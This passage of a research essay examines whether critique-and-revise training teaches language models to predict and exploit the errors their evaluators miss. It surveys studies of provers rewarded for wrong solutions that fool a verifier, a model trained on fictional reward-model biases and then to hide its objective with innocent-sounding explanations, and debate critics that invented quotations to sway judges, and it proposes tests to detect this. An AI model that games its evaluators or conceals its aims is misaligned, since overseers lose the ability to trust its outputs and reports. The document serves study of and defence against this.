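But critics may be better able than these models to learn to predict an evaluator's verdicts, which requires recognizing the error first. Wang's smaller model got two thirds of its problems wrong before training and probably couldn't tell which ones. Rewarding a critic for finding errors encourages it to recognize them, and the scores of its critiques indicate which objections its rater confirms. Most current critics are also far larger than the models that Wang and Yue and Vance trained. The lack of evidence that these small answering models learned prediction is therefore only weak evidence about critics. It also doesn't show what happens when developers deliberately train a model on its evaluator's mistakes,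 since none of these rewards depended on predicting a verdict correctly.

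## What happens when a model is deliberately trained on its evaluator's mistakes?

Researchers have trained models to produce errors that their evaluators miss by rewarding them for such errors. Models have also been trained to exploit an evaluator's supposed flaws after reading about them. These results put a rough limit on what critique-and-revise training might teach by accident. If a model can't learn to predict its evaluator when trained to do so, a similar model is unlikely to learn it as a by-product. Accidental learning is possible if deliberate training succeeds, but not necessarily likely.

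The limit applies only to similar models and similar amounts of training. A large model trained for a long time with an ordinary reward could still learn things that a small model deliberately trained on its evaluator's mistakes did not.

### Rewarding errors that a checker accepts

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that people can easily check. A "prover" solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how convincing each solution is. The prover is a single model randomly assigned one of two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Known answers determine which solutions are correct.

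Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including some by provers from earlier rounds.
2. They then train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning, while the verifier stays fixed.

In the most successful version, the reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for attempts at the same problem. If *v* is positive, the prover receives *v* when the solution fits its role and −*v* when it doesn't. If *v* is zero or negative, the prover receives −1. The sneaky prover therefore gets the highest reward for a wrong solution that the verifier scores well above the average.

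In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, though this took more and more training as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget remained exploitable until the fourth round of retraining. A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's budget withstood every attack after the first round, at least within 8,000 training steps.

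The errors that the evaluator missed became subtler. In the first round, one convincing solution converted three hours to 150 minutes and then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A later solution was for a problem in which two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 2.875 gallons, so they have to buy three. The solution calculated 3.25 gallons and rounded up to four, but was otherwise correct.

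The prover started afresh in each round, so it had not built up knowledge of verifiers. Its errors became subtler because each new verifier had trained on earlier errors and caught the obvious ones. If raters learn to catch more errors, the errors of a model trained with their scores could also become subtler.

### Did the errors also get past people?

The training used no human judgments, but Kirchner and colleagues tested the solutions on human contractors. In the main study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the training rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. Training only for correct answers produced a stronger model, but its solutions became much harder for people to judge.

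The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot study, ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy was fairly high but fell from round to round. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but learning can't, because it should have raised accuracy.

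If the fall is real, the prover didn't need to learn anything about these contractors to mislead them. It had learned only which errors a small model misses, and most evaluators have trouble noticing minor slips in otherwise careful solutions.

The sneaky prover earns a positive reward only when its solution is wrong and the verifier still rates it above average. Each positive reward therefore marks an error the verifier missed, whereas ordinary approval doesn't show whether the accepted answer was wrong. This is about as direct a signal as training can give about which errors the verifier notices.

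The prover might still have learned only a fixed procedure, such as changing one number in a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues measured how convincing the solutions were, but didn't test whether the prover could predict which ones would pass.

They also found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. They suspect this is because a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also be responsible. If they are right, predicting an evaluator's mistakes should be easiest to learn when the same model writes and judges the answers, as in some self-critique methods.

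### Telling a model about its evaluator's flaws

The sneaky prover had to discover its evaluator's weaknesses from scores. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic instead gave a model written descriptions of its evaluator's weaknesses. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment and repeats it with Llama 3.3 70B.

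The model first trained on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and penalize health advice that tells people to see a doctor. *Diff Mining* (2026), which studies the same kind of model, describes these biases as false.

In the replication, the researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the biases that each answer exploited. They used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. They held out five biases and removed any example in which one seemed to apply or appear.

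Training made the model exploit the held-out biases more often too. It had never earned reward for exploiting them, so memorized habits alone can't explain the increase. The model must have combined what it had learned from text about reward models with a general tendency to produce whatever they supposedly score highly.

The tendency depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. They suggest that their filter kept some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, which taught the model not to exploit such biases. Both versions had read the same documents, so a model can have information about its evaluator without using it.

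The behavior extended less well to biases that first appeared in a prompt. The researchers showed the model news articles, one of which described a new preference, and asked about an unrelated article. Llama followed the preference only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. In a version of Claude Haiku, the same difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

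This experiment is better evidence about how a model uses knowledge of an evaluator than about how it acquires that knowledge. The documents described every bias explicitly, whereas a critic in training usually receives only scores. Most of the biases are also matters of taste, so a model can exploit them without detecting any errors.

### Finding the hidden objective

The final stage of training taught the model to conceal what it was doing. This matched one of the supposed biases, that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behavior. Four teams of people then investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found it.

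The replication was harder to interrogate. Automated questioning often got it to talk about reward models before the concealment training, but almost never afterwards. Two ways of prompting the model to write as someone other than the assistant revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but revealed almost nothing in the replication.

In one exchange, the model had explained photosynthesis, needlessly giving an efficiency rate as odds as well as a percentage, and had then described this in a self-critique as a distinctive feature of its style. A user asked why it did this. The version without concealment training attributed the habit to a bias in reward models, while the version with that training answered that odds were "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The second answer reads like an innocent self-assessment,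 although the model had learned to give it.

The model's internal states revealed more. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was active both when the model exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests that the model had connected the behaviors to what it knew about reward models, but the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, so its meaning isn't clear. *Diff Mining* used differences in a model's word predictions to find out what fine-tuning had taught it. The words it found included "chocolate", which pointed to one bias, and "AI", which pointed to what all the biases had in common.

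### Judges facing more persuasive models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They compared debate with a lone "consultant" that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

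| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

To make the models more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 arguments and kept the one that another model, which hadn't read the story, rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, because the selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. The debater with the right answer could quote the story against its opponent, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

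A rater who reads a revised answer without a critique is much like a judge who hears from only one consultant. A critique gives the rater something closer to an opposing argument, but only if the critic mentions the errors that the rater would otherwise miss.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on the same kind of question, with the stories again hidden from the judge. Later studies without hidden texts had more mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, lowering the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong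 ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

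The evaluator's existing beliefs also matter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models could persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones when people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth.

### Training a critic to win over one judge

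These studies mostly used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to win debates before a weaker, fixed judge. The model alternated between solving mathematics problems and critiquing the solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

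Without a critic, approval of the solver's solutions kept rising while their accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments falsely attributed to the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on known answers raised accuracy to 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, the judge favored long critiques, so the critic wrote longer ones and won almost every case. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. Within that limit, the critic learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also to quibble over wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge tended to accept them.

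Models that learned to exploit the judge could easily do so on new problems too. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it was based on known answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable weaknesses may be the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, the effect of rewarding wrong answers was mostly limited to the questions where they were rewarded. However, a judge's preference for long critiques applies to every problem, and a critic can exploit it without predicting which particular errors the judge will miss.

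In another experiment, the researchers held the solver fixed and trained the critic with known answers. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It therefore learned to detect errors much more easily than to get this judge to recognize them. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

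The critic may have been able to predict the judge's errors even though it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. It might have been able to predict exactly which solutions the judge would misjudge regardless of the critique, but training would not have rewarded it for that. The experiment puts an upper limit on how quickly this critic could use such predictions, but not on how many of the judge's errors it could predict.

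### What ordinary critique training also provides

Three features of these experiments could help a model learn to predict its evaluator:

| Training | Goal of passing the evaluator | Information about its flaws | Repeated contact with one evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky prover | Explicit | Known answers mark the missed errors | Yes, within each round |
| Model taught about reward models | Explicit | Described in words | No, the biases were fictional |
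| Trained debaters | Explicit | Only what verdicts reveal | Yes |
| Critique-and-revise training | Usually only implied by the reward | Usually only what scores reveal | Yes, if the judge or reward model is fixed |

Critique-and-revise training often gives a model repeated feedback from the same evaluator. A critic like CriticGPT gets thousands of scores from one reward model. What it learns about the reward model's mistakes may not apply to the people whose ratings the reward model imitates. The critic's exposure to human raters is less consistent, since many people share the rating work.

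Developers usually ask for accurate critiques and good revisions, not for whatever the evaluator will accept, but the wording of the request may make little difference after enough training. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to find the strongest case against every solution. The two ended up equally adversarial because each earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

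Ordinary training provides little information about an evaluator's flaws, but a model could get some elsewhere, for instance from published research on the biases of AI judges. Models can use such information without special training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that could choose a side tended to choose the one that suited the judge's described persona over the one they had previously favored.

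Developers sometimes include information about an evaluator's judgments in training. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof-writing model earned reward for predicting its verifier's scores, and OpenAI's contractors planted bugs that an existing critic had missed. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using a sneaky prover to generate flawed solutions for training critics. Such a critic would earn reward for reporting many errors that a particular verifier misses. It could learn to predict that verifier's misses if the data marked them as misses, but it could also just learn to find subtler errors.

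## How can one test which of these a model has learned?

No study described so far trained a critic and then checked whether it could predict which errors its evaluator would miss. The four tests proposed here could show which outcome training produced. Yue and Vance have already run something close to half of Test 2, on question-answering models.

All four tests need errors with known ground truth and a record of which ones the evaluator noticed. The missed errors matter most because, as Christiano and colleagues observed of their translator and simulator, two models can behave identically wherever people judge correctly.

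### Finding errors and recording who misses them

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to hard problems in medicine, science, mathematics, coding, law and Lojban, an artificial language. For most of the flawed solutions, experts recorded where the error is or what is wrong. Models made all the errors in the medical set unintentionally, while experts or models inserted many of the others on purpose.

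Qualified readers miss many of these errors. In the medical set, an individual clinician identified the recorded error in 34% of 160 flawed solutions, while the best of the 2025 models identified it in 80%. Some models were good at judging that a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the flaw. A critic's recall, the share of errors it finds, should therefore count only critiques that identify the right error.

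FindTheFlaws supplies the ground truth, but experimenters would still have to find out which errors their own evaluator misses. Several raters of the same kind need to check each error, because noticeability is a probability. If raters missed half of all errors purely at random, a single reading would sort the errors into "noticed" and "missed" groups that differed only by chance.

Planted errors give the most certain ground truth, but they may not resemble natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its 100 errors planted in ten research papers. Researchers can record misses by type on a large scale. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed how often 607 reviewers in a trial for the medical journal BMJ detected major and minor errors, and which types they missed.

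For natural errors, experts can check the work of less expert raters. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. GPT-5 checked the same answers. When the verdicts conflicted, medical experts and fact-checkers decided whether there was an error. Measured against their decisions, a first-pass annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors. The labels are public, so they are probably the best existing record of natural errors that real raters missed.

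The data have two weaknesses for this purpose. First, 389 of the 834 passages that went to the experts and fact-checkers were there only because GPT-5 had objected to them, so a critic related to GPT-5 would look unusually good at finding "missed" errors. Second, the data leave out most errors that GPT-5 and all the annotators overlooked.

Two medical experts who judged the same passage agreed only 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers only 67%, so some of the "missed errors" are probably not errors, and a critic would be right not to flag them. If a fifth of them were sound, a perfect critic would appear to find only 80% of missed errors, which could look like a blind spot.

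Published research is another source of natural errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents SPOT, a collection of errors that authors acknowledged or that led to retractions. Such errors can enlarge the missed group, but they provide few caught errors for comparison, because authors usually correct the ones reviewers notice before publication.

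Untrained critics may already find many of these errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a model would have caught more than half of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT. If a critic finds nearly all of the errors before training, training can't improve it much, so the test needs errors that are hard for the model as well as for the evaluator.

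### Test 1: recall on noticed and missed errors

Test 1 measures how many errors a critic finds before and after training, counting the errors evaluators notice separately from those they miss. Suppose the critic initially finds 60% of the noticed errors and 40% of the missed ones.

| | Noticed errors found | Missed errors found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
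| After training, result A | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| After training, result B | 90% | 42% | 48 points |

Subtle errors are hard for everyone, so any critic will tend to find fewer of the errors that raters miss, even before it has learned anything from the evaluator. The test is therefore how much this gap changes with training. In result A, the gap stays at 20 points, which indicates that the critic learned general error detection. In result B, it widens by 28 points, which indicates that the evaluator's attention shaped what the critic learned.

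Equal gains in percentage points can be different shares of the errors the critic used to overlook. In result A, the critic now finds 63% of the noticed errors it used to overlook (25 of every 40) but only 42% of the missed errors it used to overlook (25 of every 60). That could count as a slight tilt toward noticed errors. In result B, the same figures are 75% and 3%, so both measures support the same conclusion.

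Difficulty could also widen the gap during training, if subtle errors are harder to learn to detect. To measure this effect, one could train a second copy of the critic for just as long on the same answers, but reward it according to ground truth. If the second copy reaches 90% and 62%, its gap has grown by eight points without any influence from the rater, so about 20 of the 28 points in result B come from the rater's verdicts.

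A third copy could learn from verdicts with as many mistakes as the rater's, but placed at random. Yue and Vance used a similar control, adding random rejections to an answer key until their models said "I don't know" as often as those trained with strict judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 89% to 98% when trained with the judges. Without the control, the judges' particular doubts would have seemed to cause the whole loss.

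Experimenters can also vary how noticeable an error is without changing the error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators are less likely to detect factual errors in answers that sound more assertive. An experimenter could therefore put the same false citation in a hesitant version of an answer and a confident one. If training with raters improved the critic's recall mainly on the hesitant version, and training with ground truth improved it on both, a difference in difficulty could hardly explain the result.

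Two more precautions are necessary:

- Some of the answers should be sound, because a critic can raise its recall simply by objecting more often. Recall is comparable only at similar rates of false alarms.
- The two groups should contain equally serious errors. If the missed errors are mostly trivial, a critic may leave them out for good reasons.

The test needs a fair number of errors. Splitting the 160 flawed medical solutions in FindTheFlaws by the clinician's results would give about 55 noticed and 105 missed errors. With those groups, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 10 points, assuming the results before and after training are independent. The test could therefore detect a change of 28 points but not one of eight.

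Even a clear result B leaves two explanations. The critic may no longer recognize the errors that raters miss, or it may recognize them and leave them out. To find out which, experimenters can show it each passage and require a verdict, much as Yue and Vance recovered the capitals by blocking the words "I don't know". If the critic then identifies 65% of the missed errors instead of 42%, it can still detect many errors that it doesn't mention.

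That wouldn't yet be evidence that the critic can predict which errors its raters miss, since it may have learned only that objections to citations earn no reward. Result A doesn't rule out that ability either, because a critic that had it and still reported those errors would also improve on both groups.

### Test 2: two evaluators with different blind spots

Test 2 trains two copies of one model, each under an evaluator that misses different errors. In the business-report example, one evaluator might check every sum but no sources, and the other every source but no sums. Both copies then critique the same new reports.

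| | Slips found | False citations found |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained with the rater who skips sources | 85% | 45% |
| Copy trained with the rater who skips sums | 50% | 80% |

In this hypothetical result, the first copy does 40 points better on slips than on false citations, and the second does 30 points worse. This 70-point difference can't come from one kind of error being harder to detect, because both copies face the same errors and would both do worse on the harder kind.

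The design also accounts for mistakes that a model and its judge shared before training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. A critic that misses the same errors as its judge may therefore have missed them before training too. But two copies of one model are equally similar to each judge at the start, so any difference that appears between them must come from training.

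Yue and Vance report the closest existing result. They compared pairs of judges on correct answers that one judge accepted and the other rejected. In 43 of 44 pairs, the model trained with the rejecting judge refused such answers more often on new questions. The models' refusals therefore tracked their own judges' doubts, at least by kind of question. No one has tested whether a critic would similarly track the errors its evaluator misses.

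Suitable pairs of evaluators are hard to find. On one of Yue and Vance's sets of questions, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the judge. Changing a judge's instructions may not help much, since that can make it stricter or more lenient about everything. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), a judge prompted one way missed 44 of 74 planted number errors and 29 of 49 sequence errors. Prompted another way, it missed more of both kinds, 56 and 44 respectively.

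A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for false claims that two models both accept shows how much this matters. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of errors that two evaluators miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose each evaluator misses 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.3. Out of 1,000 errors, both evaluators miss 88, and each misses another 112 that the other catches. Only those 224 errors can show which evaluator a copy follows.

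Pairing models from different developers doesn't reliably solve this. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal states, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. Creating the difference on purpose would be safer, either by giving one group of raters the sources and another a spreadsheet, or by setting some verdicts by hand, as Yue and Vance did.

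The test also requires evaluators whose misses follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on weaker models' labels, suggests that how well the student does depends partly on how easily it can imitate its supervisor's mistakes. In its experiments, the strongest students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation, in which a student improves on its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. If a copy doesn't follow its evaluator, the evaluator's misses might therefore have been too irregular to learn. Running the test with several sizes of model would also show whether stronger critics are less likely than weaker ones to learn their evaluators' blind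 spots.

Even a stronger judge can't replace ground truth in deciding which copy is right if the trained model can fool it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models under different judges and scored them with a separate "gold-standard" judge. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which also did well on a widely used benchmark.

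In the second half of Test 2, each copy predicts whether its rater would object to each new report, and experimenters compare its predictions with both raters' verdicts. A copy that has learned about its own rater should match that rater's verdicts better than the other's. But a copy with an inherited blind spot would pass this test too, because it would predict no objection to errors it doesn't detect.

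### Test 3: predicting misses on new errors

Separating prediction from a shared blind spot requires asking the model whether each report contains an error and whether the rater would object to it. Suppose two critics answer both questions about 100 reports with errors that the rater missed.

| | Finds the error, expects a miss | Finds the error, expects an objection | Finds no error, expects no objection |
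|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with an inherited blind spot | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Critic that predicts its evaluator | 55 | 15 | 30 |

Both critics correctly expect no objection in 85 cases. Only the cases in the first column of numbers count as predicted misses, because in those the critic recognizes an error and expects the rater to overlook it. The test must also include errors the rater noticed, since a critic that never expected an objection would be right about every missed error.

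Experimenters can also point out an error to the model and ask only how likely the rater is to notice it. This measures how well the model predicts the rater, even if it couldn't have found the error alone. A model that does well here but can't find errors unaided has only one of the two abilities it needs to predict which errors evaluators miss.

#### Baselines

A model with no information about its own rater might still predict quite well which errors that rater misses, because most evaluators miss the hard ones. One baseline is therefore a measure of difficulty, such as the share of unrelated critics, or of raters from another group, that find each error. The other is the same model before critique training.

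Suppose we score predictions by how well they rank missed errors above noticed ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. If ranking by difficulty alone scores 0.70, the untrained model 0.74 and the trained model 0.75, training has taught the model almost nothing about its rater. If the trained model scores 0.86 for its own rater and 0.75 for the other copy's rater, it has learned something specific to its own rater.

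The untrained baseline could well be high. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports that language models can learn to predict a judge's score for their own answers with very little data, and argues that the ability is mostly present before this training. The improvement persisted with judges not used in training, which suggests that the models had learned about judges or quality in general. *RPRA* (2026) studies whether models can predict a judge's score before they write the answer.

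Predicting a judge's scores is easier than predicting its misses. If the judge is usually right, a model can predict most of its scores just by telling good answers from bad ones. A test of evaluator prediction therefore has to score the model only on wrong answers, where a model that only recognizes errors will predict low scores even for the errors the judge misses.

#### Reading predictions from internal states

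A model may not report everything it could predict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that models can reason about their graders without writing that reasoning down. Sheshadri and colleagues' model gave innocent explanations for habits that exploited supposed flaws in reward models. A critic's statement that it can't predict what its rater will miss therefore isn't good evidence that it lacks the ability.

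One test is to train the critic briefly to predict which errors evaluators miss, using a few hundred labeled examples, and to do the same with a copy of the model that had no critique training. If the critic then predicts misses better than the copy on new errors, critique training probably left it with useful information that its answers before the brief training didn't show.

Another remedy is to train a probe to predict misses from the model's internal states, but a probe can succeed without learning what evaluators miss. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models both accepted. It scored 0.82, while ordinary probes that had learned only to separate true claims from false ones scored 0.90 on the same claims. A probe for missed errors therefore has to beat a plain error probe, or it may have learned only which errors the model recognizes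 clearly. The detector's score also fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, so the test should include kinds of error that the probe hasn't seen.

A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding information already in the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, which trains a second probe on random labels. Here, each narrow type of error would be randomly labeled "missed" or "noticed". If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success is weak evidence that the model already had the information.

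Another baseline is a classifier given only the text of the report. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, a model's input determines its internal states, so information in those states was also in the input in some form. If report length and the number of citations predict the rater's misses as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has learned anything about the rater.

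#### Information and use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled experiments that probes could extract a property accurately even when the model's task didn't require it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening in the model.

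The usual intervention removes the model's information about its rater and measures what changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the necessary control, which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the model's internal states. If the critic starts to mention false citations after the first removal but not after the random one, it was probably using the information about its rater to leave them out.

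A similar intervention has worked on a model's representation of graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* cites a finding by Anthropic that steering a model's internal states against this representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. But such interventions can be imprecise. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges them by whether they change the intended property completely and leave other properties alone. An intervention meant to remove information about the rater might also damage the critic's ability to recognize false citations, so experimenters would have to measure that ability again afterward.

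### Test 4: which errors survive revision

In Test 4, the model revises reports with known errors. To tell repair from concealment, experimenters check each revised report against ground truth, count the errors that remain and any new ones, and then ask fresh raters how noticeable the remaining errors are.

Suppose a set of reports contains 100 slips, which raters usually notice, and 100 false citations, which they usually miss. A model that has learned to detect errors in general might leave 20 slips and 30 false citations uncorrected. A model that leaves 20 slips and 90 false citations may fail to notice false citations, be unable to repair them, or leave them because it predicts that nobody will check.

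Pointing out each false citation shows whether the model can repair it. If it then fixes nearly all of them, lack of skill isn't the explanation. To separate a blind spot from the use of a prediction, experimenters can change what the model reads about the rater:

| Note to the reviser | False citations left by a model with a blind spot | False citations left by a model that uses predictions |
|---|---|---|
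| None | 90 | 90 |
| A librarian with no say in the score will look up every source | 60 | 60 |
| The rater will look up every source | 60 | 25 |

Both notes reduce the number of false citations, possibly because any mention of sources prompts the model to check them. The extra 35 repairs in the last row occur only when the person checking sources also determines the score. Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison by attributing the same preference either to a reward model or to someone else.

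Adding the notes tests whether the model uses information about its rater, but because the notes supply that information, the result doesn't establish that the model learned the rater's habits during training. Stronger evidence would combine this result with Test 3, where the model has to predict which errors a rater misses when it knows that rater only from scores.

Experimenters should also track revisions error by error, as Yue and Vance did with their models' answers. Training with a grader that had the right answers turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers in every hundred into right ones, but also turned 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. For models trained only on their own majority answers, the corresponding figures were 0.8 and 1.1. Much of the change therefore came from training itself rather than from the grader's information. A similar control for revision would be a copy of the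 model trained with verdicts that contain no information about citations.

### Which results would settle the question?

The table below gives the results to expect if a model has learned only one of the three things. The effect of evaluator prediction on critiques or revisions depends on how the model uses its predictions.

| Test | General detection | Inherited blind spot | Evaluator prediction |
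|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall before and after training | Rises for noticed and missed errors | Rises mainly for noticed errors | Either pattern, depending on use |
| 2. Copies with different evaluators | Both copies find the same kinds of error | Each copy overlooks what its own evaluator misses | Each copy predicts its own evaluator's misses best, including for errors it recognizes |
| 3. Predicting misses on new errors | No better than the baselines | No better than the baselines on errors it recognizes | Better than both baselines on errors it recognizes |
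| 4. Errors left after revision | Fewer of both kinds | Errors the evaluator misses remain, whoever determines the score | Depends on use; may change with what the model reads about the rater |

Tests 2 and 3 together could show decisively that a model has learned to predict what its evaluator misses. Each copy would have to recognize new errors and predict which ones its own evaluator will miss. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those of the untrained model, the difficulty measure and the other copy. A blind spot couldn't produce this result, because the predictions concern errors the model has identified. Prior knowledge of careless readers couldn't produce it either, because both copies started with the same knowledge.

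The best evidence for an inherited blind spot would be a crossover in Test 2 that remains when experimenters ask each copy directly whether a passage is sound. If the crossover disappears then, the copies can still detect the errors and have only stopped reporting them. Strong evidence for general detection would be both copies getting better at detecting errors that both evaluators reliably miss, with no increase in false alarms, because copying either evaluator's verdicts on those errors can't produce that improvement.

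Several results that might look striking would remain ambiguous:

- A wider gap in Test 1 could come from a blind spot, a habit of leaving out certain objections, or prediction.
- A successful probe could reflect difficulty or information that the model never uses.
- A failure to predict misses could mean that the model lacks the information or that the questions didn't bring it out.
- False citations that remain after revision could reflect a lack of skill.

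Since the three outcomes can coexist in one model, an average over all errors could hide them. The analysis should therefore report results separately for each kind of error.

The easiest version to run would use planted errors and two model judges with blind spots chosen by the experimenters. A positive result would show that critique training can teach a model to predict which errors an evaluator misses, but not that training with human raters does, because people are less consistent than a fixed judge. To test that, experimenters would need to train critics on the verdicts of two groups of raters and have other members of the same groups check the new errors.
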